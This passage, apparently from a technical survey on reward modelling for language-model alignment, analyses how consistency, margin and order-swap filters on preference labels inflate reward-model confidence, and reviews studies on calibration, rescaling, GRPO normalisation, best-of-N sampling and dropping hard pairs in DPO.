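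With a budget of 10,000 verdicts, a developer could label 10,000 pairs once or 2,500 pairs four times. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, single verdicts average out to the right probabilities across many similar pairs, as long as the developer keeps the verdicts that go against the majority. Repeated verdicts are most useful for finding out why the verdicts on a pair are split. If the same people see the pair again, those who are indifferent will often change their answers, while those with firm but opposing views will mostly repeat theirs.

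## Whether filtering makes reward models overconfident on close pairs

A consistency filter deletes split verdicts, which help keep a reward model's confidence down. Suppose each verdict on a pair favours response A with probability 60%. A reward model trained on one verdict for each of many such pairs learns to predict 60%. If the developer collects two verdicts per pair and keeps only the pairs where they match, 36% of the pairs survive with the label A and 16% with the label B. A is the label on 36 of every 52 surviving pairs, so the reward model learns to predict 69%.

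### How the filter multiplies the margin

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a verdict names A instead of B are e^Δ. If a pair needs k matching verdicts to survive, and the verdicts are independent, the odds that its label is A are

(e^Δ)^k = e^(kΔ)

The label therefore follows σ(kΔ) instead of σ(Δ). Multiplying every true reward by k fits the filtered labels exactly, so with enough data the reward model's scores end up k times too large.

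| True share preferring A | Learned from two matching verdicts | Learned from five matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The reward model still predicts 50% for exact ties, because the two labels remain equally common. It becomes overconfident on pairs with a modest preference. If the filter requires two matching verdicts, the overconfidence is greatest when about 75% of people prefer A, where the model predicts 90%. If it requires five, the overconfidence is greatest near 65%, where the model predicts 96%.

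This inflation comes from the loss of contrary labels, not the loss of close pairs. The formula holds at every margin, so with enough data, a reward model that can represent the true rewards learns the same inflated scores however few close pairs remain. A filter that used only the true margin and ignored the label would also remove close pairs, but the remaining labels would still follow σ(Δ).

Real margin filters rarely select on margin alone. Lin and colleagues' filter removed many pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with the recorded label, so it removed contrary labels too. This may be why their reward models became more confident but hardly more accurate.

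### Order swaps cancel position bias

With an order bias of b, the odds of a verdict for A are e^(Δ+b) when A comes first and e^(Δ−b) when it comes second. Multiplying these odds cancels the bias and gives e^(2Δ), so a surviving label favours A with probability σ(2Δ).

For a pair with Δ = 2, 88% of people prefer A. If the developer asks a judge with b = 2 to compare the pair once, in a random order, the judge picks A 74% of the time. After an order-swap filter, 98% of the surviving labels favour A. The filter therefore changes the reward model from underconfident to overconfident on this pair.

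Swapping the order of two responses can't expose or cancel a bias c towards the longer one. The surviving label follows σ(2(Δ + c)), so the filter doubles the length bias along with the margin Δ. If the responses are equally good and c = 0.4, the probability that the label favours the longer one rises from 60% to 69%.

### Labels without noise

A judge that always returns its most probable answer gives deterministic labels, so every label that survives filtering names the response the judge rates higher. No finite set of scores then minimises the loss, because doubling the scores of a reward model that already ranks every pair as labelled lowers the loss further. The loss on a pair is 0.079 at a margin of 2.5, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

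In practice, a limit such as a penalty on large weights or the end of training stops the growth. For example, Fang and colleagues trained their reward models for only one or two passes through the data, with a small weight penalty, and chose the version that did best on held-out pairs. When the labels are noiseless, choices like these determine how confident the reward model becomes, and the factor of k no longer applies.

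An agreement filter can have the same effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used one that kept an original label only if a particular reward model agreed with it. A new reward model that learned the same ranking would fit all of those labels, so they would not limit the size of its scores.

### Majority votes inflate scores less

Developers who collect several verdicts per pair often keep the majority verdict instead of requiring unanimity. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares training a classifier on the majority label with training it on all the labels. In the paper's basic model, m people label each item independently, and the probability of each label follows a logistic curve, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

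Training on all the labels recovers the right scores. Training on the majority label from m people makes the scores too large by a factor that grows like √m, because the vote is uncertain only when the margin is within about 1/√m of zero. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority label from five people is A 68% of the time. If only pairs with unanimous labels are kept, the label is A 88% of the time. Majority voting distorts the scores less than requiring unanimity because it keeps the pairs on which people split, some of them with the less popular label.

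The proofs also give a reason to use majority labels. Ranking depends on the relative size of the classifier's weights, not their overall scale. If the logistic curve is right, the variance of the weights' estimated direction falls like 1/m with all the labels and only like 1/√m with majority labels. If the curve is wrong, its error remains on every item, so extra labels per item eventually stop helping the method that uses all the labels, while majority labels keep their 1/√m improvement. A developer who doubts that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model could therefore get a better ranking from majority labels, but the probabilities would be worse.

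This advantage is limited when few items are close, because majority voting then removes nearly all the noise and the fit becomes unstable, much as it does with a deterministic judge. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no one can recover the correct scale from majority labels alone without knowing how many people voted and what curve they followed. A developer who downloads an already cleaned dataset may lack this information.

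The researchers tested their predictions on images. In the first experiment, 39 people had labelled each of 108 photographs as one of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting or the blue grosbeak. The researchers trained simple classifiers with between 1 and 35 labels per photograph and repeated the procedure 100 times. Both methods became more accurate with more labels, but using all the labels gave significantly better accuracy and calibration.

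The second experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. People agreed unanimously on more than 80% of the images, and across the whole set, training on majority labels and training on all the labels performed almost alike. On only the 441 images where at most 90% of people agreed, majority labels gave less improvement than all the labels. In a third experiment, with simulated labellers, training on all the labels also beat more advanced ways of combining them into a single label.

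These results support the theory for data with real disagreement and suggest that it matters little for data with almost none. But the experiments used image classifiers, and majority voting is milder than a consistency filter.

### Confidence with hard and soft labels

Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by training reward models on the same pairs with either vote shares or majority labels. The majority labels led to larger score margins, as the theory predicts. Larger margins are justified if the reward model has also become more accurate, so the table shows five comparisons where accuracy barely changed, all on the PPE-P benchmark. Lower Brier scores are better.

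| Training data and model size | Accuracy: soft labels | Accuracy: majority labels | Brier: soft labels | Brier: majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 60.4% | 59.9% | 0.234 | 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.262 | 0.310 |

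With majority labels, the reward models gave clearly worse probabilities in four of the five rows, though they picked the better response about equally often. For PersonalLLM, where the votes come from ten reward models rather than people, the average loss rose from 0.76 to 1.23; always predicting 50% would have given a loss of 0.69. HelpSteer2 is the exception, perhaps partly because the datasets differ in how often the votes split.

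The experiment probably understates the effect of a consistency filter. Training on majority labels keeps pairs with a 3–2 vote, which a unanimity rule would delete. Fang and colleagues also discarded every evenly split pair before training, so neither version learned from them.

### What calibration scores measure

The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines for preference predictions. The evaluator groups the predictions into bins and finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and how often people chose the predicted response. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. If a bin's predictions average 90% and people choose the predicted response 75% of the time, its gap is 15 points.

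Published error figures vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter baseline model, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two reward models that predict probabilities for different quality grades. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 2.8% on another benchmark, RM-Bench, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model.

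WildReward was trained on people's reactions to chatbot answers in real conversations, sorted into four levels from rejection to satisfaction, after neutral or unclear reactions were discarded. Despite this filtering, its predictions were more accurate when its scores differed more. Accuracy was 87% on the half of the predictions with a score difference above 0.2. Overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, depending on model size, which implies roughly 67% to 70% on the other half.

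However, Peng and colleagues obtained the 2.8% figure after rescaling the score differences on half of the benchmark's pairs and testing on the rest. This result shows that rescaling worked on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that the original scores were calibrated.

These benchmarks also give every pair a designated better response. They test whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it picks that response, but not whether it predicts a 60–40 split when people are divided 60–40. Inflated scores can even improve measured calibration. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of obvious pairs but gives its choices a probability of only 85%. Doubling its margins raises that probability to 97% and cuts the error from 10 points to 2. The same doubling would make a correct 60% prediction on a close pair too confident.

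For close pairs, a better target is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response, as in *Judging with Confidence* (2025).

Overconfidence can also come from the judge, even without filtering. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured it for a language-model judge on 490 pairs. When the judge gave response A between an 80% and 100% chance of winning, its average estimate was 88%, but A won only 76% of the time. When the estimate was between 60% and 80%, it averaged 69%, and A won 46% of the time. Probabilities taken from the judge's internal scores for its one-letter answer were worse, with an average error of 27 points compared with 12 for the probabilities it stated. A developer who used those internal probabilities as soft labels would train on overconfident targets.

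### Do reward models recognize contested pairs?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs on which people disagree, using the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In a sample the researchers read by hand, most disagreements came from factors such as length, level of detail or an unclear request rather than annotators' mistakes.

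The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on either majority labels or all the individual labels, and tested them on 500 other pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 66%. Training on all the labels reduced this to 58%. On pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the average was 79% with majority labels and 67% with all the labels. Keeping the dissenting labels lowered confidence, as expected from the theory.

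Zhang and colleagues found that a small difference between a reward model's scores for two responses did not help identify contested pairs. They measured how often a strongly contested pair had a smaller score difference than an agreed one, where chance is 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority labels or on all labels. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40.

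Part of the overconfidence on contested pairs therefore comes from something other than filtering. The responses in such a pair can differ greatly in length or style, and a reward model may treat this as a large difference in quality. Models that also predicted how much opinions would vary did better, with the researchers' own versions scoring 0.58 to 0.65, so it was possible to learn something about disagreement.

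Language-model judges had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed, 73% of pairs where they agreed on a winner, and 43% of ties. An order-swap filter keeps a contested pair as a clear preference if the judge picks the same response in both orders.

### Does confidence matter if the ranking is right?

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model needs to put responses in the right order but doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a developer samples 100 answers and picks the one with the highest score, multiplying all the scores by five doesn't change which one is picked, and neither does any other transformation that preserves their order. The paper calls this goal "order consistency" and shows that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether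 each response won or lost, can replace a Bradley-Terry model.

This is a good reply to the inflation derived above when the reward model is used to select among sampled answers, because multiplying every reward by k preserves the ranking. It is less complete for policy optimization with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, where the size of the scores also matters. Confidence also matters when a developer uses it to decide which comparisons to send to a person or a stronger model, a use that Peng and colleagues suggest.

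The argument also needs the ranking to be right on close pairs, but the theory guarantees little for them. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close. They prove that if a reward model agrees with nearly all the annotators' labels, its chance of ordering a pair correctly is at least roughly the square of the annotators' accuracy on equally close pairs. This lower bound is about 90% where annotators are right 95% of the time, but about 36% where they are right 60% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

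Another result in the same paper supports comparing responses with similar rewards. The researchers bound the error in an estimated reward difference by an expression with p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is the probability of preferring one response over the other. Other things being equal, the bound is about seven times as large at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5, and about 35 times as large at p = 0.99. They conclude that comparisons should be between responses "relatively close in reward". Their view that probabilities are unimportant therefore does not support filtering out close pairs.

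### Rescaling after training

If filtering inflates every margin by the same factor, a developer who needs probabilities can correct them with temperature scaling, which takes little compute. It divides every margin by one number, T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out pairs. For example, if keeping only pairs with two matching verdicts has doubled every margin, T = 2 restores the correct probabilities.

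The held-out pairs must not have gone through the same filter. Filtered pairs follow σ(kΔ), just like the training data, so the inflated reward model looks perfectly calibrated on them and the best T is 1.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that rescaling on cleaned labels can worsen calibration against individual annotators' labels. They built a small artificial dataset with two groups of points whose labels were certain and a third on which annotators split 70–30. They trained a classifier on majority labels, then rescaled it on more majority labels. Its calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but its error against individual annotators' labels rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. The chosen T was 0.62, which is below 1, so rescaling made an overconfident classifier more confident.

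The same happened to a lesser degree with a real classifier on CIFAR-10H. Majority labels gave a T of 2.03, while the full range of annotators' answers gave 3.18. Both values reduced confidence, but 2.03 did not reduce it enough.

Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn annotation per example worked as well as the full distribution of annotations on all their benchmarks. The occasional minority answers average out over many examples, as they do in training. A developer could apply this to a reward model by setting aside some pairs before filtering and keeping one randomly chosen verdict on each.

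Those verdicts should preferably come from people, because order bias makes a judge's preferences look weaker than they are. In the example with Δ = 2 and b = 2, rescaling to match the judge's 74% would divide the filtered margin by nearly 4 instead of 2, which would leave the reward model underconfident.

### When rescaling fails

A single value of T works only if the inflation is the same everywhere, but the inflation depends on how sensitive verdicts are to framing. Suppose each pair goes to one annotator, who sees it under five framings. On poetry, each annotator chooses A 60% of the time, independently under each framing. On politics, 60% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B. The filter removes most of the poetry pairs and none of the political ones. The surviving labels favour A 88% of the time on poetry and 60% on politics.

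Dividing all the margins by 2.5 gives 69% for poetry and 54% for politics, both of which are wrong. A separate divisor for each topic would fix this if the developer knew where the topics differed and had unfiltered labels for each.

Filtering can also change which response the reward model ranks higher if it inflates some weights more than others. Suppose people value an extra correct fact at 2 and each paragraph saved at 1. Annotators waver when responses differ in facts, so a filter with two framings doubles that weight to 4. They don't waver about length, so that weight stays at 1. Now suppose one response has an extra fact but is three paragraphs longer than the other. Its true margin is 2 − 3 = −1, so 27% of people prefer it. The reward model gives it a margin of 4 − 3 = 1 and predicts 73%. Dividing both weights by the same number cannot correct the order. Comparisons that involve this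 trade-off could correct it, but they tend to be close, and a strict filter removes most of them.

Rescaling doesn't change Zhang and colleagues' result either. Their test depends only on how the pairs rank by score difference, and dividing every difference by T leaves that ranking unchanged.

The problem is more basic if the reward model has never seen a close pair, as can happen with a deterministic judge or a margin filter. Several reward functions may then fit the clear comparisons but disagree about close ones. In the earlier example, three sets of values for an extra fact and a saved paragraph fitted a clear win: 2 and 1, 3 and 0.5, or 1 and 1.5. For a response with one more fact and two more paragraphs, they predict that 50%, 88% and 12% of people, respectively, will prefer it. A larger T moves the last two predictions towards 50%, but it also weakens the correct prediction on the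 clear pair and can't show which set of values is right.

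## Whether policy optimization depends on fine distinctions

A reward model's mistakes on close pairs matter only if they make the language model worse. Whether they do depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores. Some algorithms use the size of score differences and others use only the order of the scores, and most give the highest-scoring responses far more influence than the rest.

### Reward scale under a KL penalty

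The policy that maximizes the usual objective, average reward minus a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty of strength β, has an exact form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the reward for response y. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose the starting model gives responses A and B equally often, and A's true reward is 1 higher than B's. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal policy picks A over B 73% of the time. If a filter that requires two matching verdicts has doubled every reward, the policy picks A 88% of the time, just as it would if β were halved. In general, making rewards k times too large has the same effect as making β k times too small, so a developer who notices the model drifting too far can correct the error by raising β.

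The formula also shows that, under a weak penalty, the policy turns a small difference in reward into a strong preference. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a margin of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. If the reward model ranks the two responses wrongly, the policy will strongly favour the worse one, but the loss in quality is still only the small true margin between them.

### Groups of nearly equal scores

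GRPO, described earlier, raises or lowers the probability of each response in a group according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows the result for two groups of four responses, with and without the division.

| Rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 2 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 2, 0, −2, 0 |
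| 2.01, 2.00, 1.99, 2.00 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 0.01, 0, −0.01, 0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels any factor that multiplies all of them. The scale inflation caused by filtering therefore has no effect, even if it differs between prompts. For example, if filtering has inflated rewards fivefold on poetry and not at all on politics, GRPO puts both on the same scale. But it can't correct errors in the order of responses within a group.

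The division also makes a difference of 0.01 count as much as a difference of 2. This is useful if the small difference is real, but harmful if it is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise, and concludes that the division is harmful when the rewards are noisy and tightly clustered. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, dropping the division improved the quality and variety of the trained model's answers. Dropping it had little effect when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

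*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result. When rewards are noisy, the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for that prompt. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this minimum error.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, as in the last column of the table. Lambert points out that when only one or two responses to a hard question are correct, the rewards vary little, and the variant gives less weight to what may be a valuable example. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the division speeds up training. In its tests on mathematics problems, the benefit was greatest in the middle of training and on harder problems. Mathematical answers can be marked right or wrong, so these results are weak evidence of how the division would work with a learned reward model that scores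 four decent essays almost equally.

GRPO therefore depends on fine distinctions whenever the sampled responses are similar, which becomes more common as the policy's responses become less varied. The harm from reward model errors depends on whether they are random. Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts, so they slow training but largely cancel out, whereas systematic errors accumulate. If the reward model slightly favours the longer of two equally good responses, every such group pushes the policy towards longer responses, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes each push as strong as one from a clear difference in quality.

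### A theorem about the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that policy optimization depends mainly on how well the reward model ranks the best responses. Their theorem concerns the optimal policy given above. It measures true quality by percentile, so a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of the starting model's responses. It assumes that the reward model's scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, though some may go to the wrong responses. It also assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover a reward model that scores two equally good responses differently because one is longer.

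Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, so a faulty reward model moves the policy exactly as far as a perfect one. The chance that the trained model's response beats a random response from the starting model is

∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where q(u) is the true percentile of the response with score u. The factor e^(u/β) makes high scores count for much more than low ones. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the total weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

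The table applies the formula to several kinds of error. The last one is not among the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined.

| Error in the reward model | Win rate at β = 0.1 | Win rate at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| Worst 60% in reverse order | 89% | 98% |
| Worst 90% in reverse order | 64% | 97% |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 89% | 92% |
| Best 40% in reverse order | 69% | 62% |
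| Best 1% and worst 1% exchanged | 81% | 59% |

Ranking the best 40% of responses correctly is almost as good as ranking all of them correctly, even if the rest are in reverse order. With a weak penalty, ranking the best 10% correctly is enough. When the best 40% are in reverse order, weakening the penalty lowers the win rate from 69% to 62%. This is over-optimization, in which further training on a faulty reward makes the model worse.

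But whether the top dominates depends on how hard the developer optimizes. At β = 0.1, reversing the worst 90% does far more damage than reversing the best 10%.

The theorem gives less support to the claim that close pairs matter. Suppose a reward model correctly orders every pair of responses more than two percentile points apart, but may get any closer pair wrong. No response can be more than two points out of place, so the win rate falls by at most two points, whatever β is. Reversing the order of the best 40% of responses is so harmful because it also reverses pairs nearly 40 points apart. Exchanging the best and worst 1% involves few responses, but it gives the worst ones the highest scores, and the win rate falls by 39 points at β = 0.02.

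However, two responses near the top may be close in percentile rank but far apart in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the gap between the 90th percentile and the 99.9th is 1.8 standard deviations, about the same as the gap between the 50th and the 96th. But if quality has a ceiling, as when several answers are all complete and correct, the best responses will be nearly tied.

### Refining rubrics with good and great responses

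Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion with rubrics instead of a reward model trained on preference pairs. A rubric is a list of weighted yes/no criteria, such as whether a medical answer names the right diagnosis. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. The researchers then gave it two responses and asked it to add or sharpen criteria to tell them apart. In one version, both responses came from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and in another, both came from a great one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other versions used four pairs of great responses, either from Gemini 2.5 Pro or from a more diverse set of strong models. For these, the system repeatedly scored the candidates, took the two highest-scoring ones and refined the rubric to separate them.

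The researchers used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The table gives the win rates.

| Rubric | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
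| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Refining the rubrics with one great pair gave better results than using one good pair in all four columns, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Using four great pairs added another 1.6 to 6.7 points, and making those pairs diverse added 0.4 to 3.0 more. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, but great pairs also gave higher scores on separate medical and financial benchmarks with criteria from experts. In longer training runs in medicine and finance, models trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair soon peaked, then got worse. Models trained on rubrics refined with four great and diverse pairs declined much later.

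The experiment varied the quality of the responses but not how close they were to each other. It also had no version with four good pairs, so it can't show how much of the largest gains came from quality and how much from the number of comparisons.

A second test is more relevant to the question. The researchers measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on 1,000 prompts, using pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B and pairs from the weaker base model. They counted tied rubric scores as errors, which is why some figures are below 50%.

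| Rubric | Pairs from the stronger model | Pairs from the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

One great pair improved agreement on the stronger model's responses by 5.5 points and on the weaker model's by 0.5. One good pair improved both by just under 2 points. Policies trained on the great-pair rubric also won more often. These results support the idea that distinctions among good responses are particularly valuable. However, the diverse rubrics produced the best policies without the highest agreement on strong responses, although the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance.

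A tie can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, two great answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the initial rubric, although only one said that the patient urgently needed a scan to confirm the diagnosis. The refined rubric added that as a criterion. The difference could affect the patient's treatment, but an order-swap filter might have discarded the pair as close if its judge had also missed it.

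### Competition at the top of best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It does not change the model, so it shows more directly how errors among high scores affect quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the selected response as

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

where Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at percentile u of the reward scores. With N = 64, about half the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores.

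Gui and colleagues checked whether reward models fail among the responses they score highest, using public data with 32 responses per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two samples, and its accuracy was 5.9 points lower with 32. For three others, picking the highest-scoring of several programs was worse than picking one at random, by up to 17 points.

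Serious failures among the top scores were therefore uncommon on these tasks, and ordinary ranking accuracy was enough to find most of them. The researchers used part of the data to predict where limiting N would help in the rest. Their measure of quality among the top scores ranked a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't with probability 0.98, compared with 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy.

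Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how a reward model can work well for small N and fail for large N. They treat each selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both groups of scores follow bell curves, the difference in their averages decides the outcome for small N and the difference in their spreads decides it for large N. When correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the advantage passes to the incorrect ones at about

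N = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. If the averages differ by 2, the turning point is about 3,000 samples, but if they differ by 1, it is about 7. A modest loss of accuracy can therefore make the failure occur with far fewer samples.

The researchers' data had 10,000 responses for each combination of problem and language model. In 71% of cases, correct responses scored higher on average, and the scores of incorrect ones varied more. Accuracy over the whole dataset still rose with the number of samples, N. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33% at 32 samples to 39% at 8,192. In the subset where over-optimization occurred, it fell from 16% to 5%.

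Both studies used problems with right and wrong answers, so ranking one correct response above another gains nothing. The failures happened when a wrong answer scored higher than any right one. This is an error on a pair with a clear winner, and it does damage when it occurs at the top of the score range. These results show that high scores need to be accurate, but not that a reward model has to make fine distinctions between excellent responses.

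### Margins in best-of-N preference data

Developers also use best-of-N sampling to build preference pairs, as Alibaba did for Qwen2, with much the same effect as a margin filter. The best of the N responses is the chosen one, and the rejected one is either the worst or a random one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. If the rejected response is a random one, the learned margin between responses at percentiles F and F′ of true quality is roughly

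N · log(F/F′)

for large N. Every margin grows with N, but not equally. With N = 16, responses at the 90th and 80th percentiles end up about 2 apart, while those at the 20th and 10th end up more than 10 apart. The reward model preserves the true order but compresses the differences among good responses and stretches those among poor ones. If the rejected response is the worst of the N, the two margins are equally large.

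A larger N also makes intermediate comparisons rare, because nearly every pair then includes one of the very best responses. In simulations with 131,072 pairs, reward models trained with N = 2 were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained with N = 8. With few pairs, the larger N did better.

The disadvantage did not appear in a test with real prompts and responses. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and a smaller N never overtook a larger one. The researchers suggest that their test pairs may have depended less on intermediate comparisons than the simulation's test pairs did.

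Pukdee and colleagues also changed how often responses of different quality appeared among the N candidates. Making high-scoring responses more common reduced accuracy on tests of safety, school mathematics and general helpfulness. Making low-scoring responses more common improved accuracy on the safety test. The safety test required the reward model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and the mathematics test required it to separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones, so extra comparisons among excellent answers were of little use. Pukdee and colleagues measured only the accuracy of reward models, not how these changes would affect a policy.

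### Close pairs and good pairs

Two excellent responses are often close in quality, and so are two terrible ones. A consistency filter removes both kinds of pair at the same rate if the judge's perceived margin is the same. Losing the terrible pairs should matter much less for policy optimization than losing the excellent ones.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In this model, responses that score below the policy's current average generally do not become more likely. If the reward model puts two such responses in the wrong order, training usually makes both less likely anyway. As the average rises during training, distinctions that mattered at the start can become irrelevant, while those among the best responses remain important.

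The researchers used this idea to adjust the standard accuracy measure so that it ignores errors when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure better predicted the improvement, as scored by a separate reward model. The adjusted measure usually predicted it better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it left most of what makes a reward model useful for training unexplained. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

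Policy optimization can stall even when the rewards rank good responses correctly. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy in which the best response earned a reward of 1, a more common mediocre response earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. Although these rewards were correct, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and then stalled there. When the researchers lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy went directly to the best one. A reward error that exaggerates the gap between a mediocre response and an excellent one can therefore speed up training, at least when the mediocre response is much more common at the start.

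Close pairs among poor responses could still be useful because they may teach the reward model how to weigh one merit against another. In the earlier example, people valued an extra fact at 2 and a saved paragraph at 1, but values of 3 and 0.5 fitted the clear win equally well. A policy trained on the second set of values could add 14 paragraphs to gain five facts, which the reward model would rate as an improvement of 8 and people would rate as a loss of 4. Optimization can thus turn a mistake about close trade-offs into a large error on a pair with an obvious winner.

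A close pair of poor answers, in which one has more facts and the other is shorter, would help prevent this if people weigh facts against length the same way for good answers. A clear pair in which one response is far too long for the facts it adds would also help, and a consistency filter would usually keep it. The danger is greatest when the training data contain neither kind of pair.

Some evidence suggests that filters remove close pairs among good responses. Feng and colleagues' judges were much less consistent when one capable model had written all the answers, so an order-swap filter would discard more of the comparisons that resemble a strong policy's own samples. Agreement between the initial rubrics and GPT-4.1 was low on the stronger model's responses, which suggests that automatic scoring is also less reliable for those responses.

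Neither result shows how losing close pairs affects a policy. A direct test would remove close pairs of good responses from one dataset and the same number of close pairs of poor responses from another, train a reward model on each, and compare the resulting policies. Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiment comes closest to this test, but it added comparisons between great responses instead of removing them, and its rewards did not come from a Bradley-Terry model.

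## What happens to trained models when close pairs are dropped

Several research teams have trained language models with and without the preference pairs they considered hard, close or doubtful. They chose which pairs to remove based on margin, training loss or disagreement between reward models and labels. None applied a consistency filter and then reported accuracy separately on close pairs, so their experiments give only indirect evidence about such filters. Most trained with DPO and compared the models by win rate.

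### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed the pairs that DPO-trained models predicted worst. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and used each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it was not trained on. They did this three times and classed pairs with a high average loss as difficult. This loss stands in for a slower measure of difficulty, the training step after which a model reliably ranks the recorded winner above the loser. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.92.

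The team trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller set of about 7,000 pairs. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs gave better results than training on all of them. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest.

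The table compares results, in percent, for ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback and DPO on the easiest half. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

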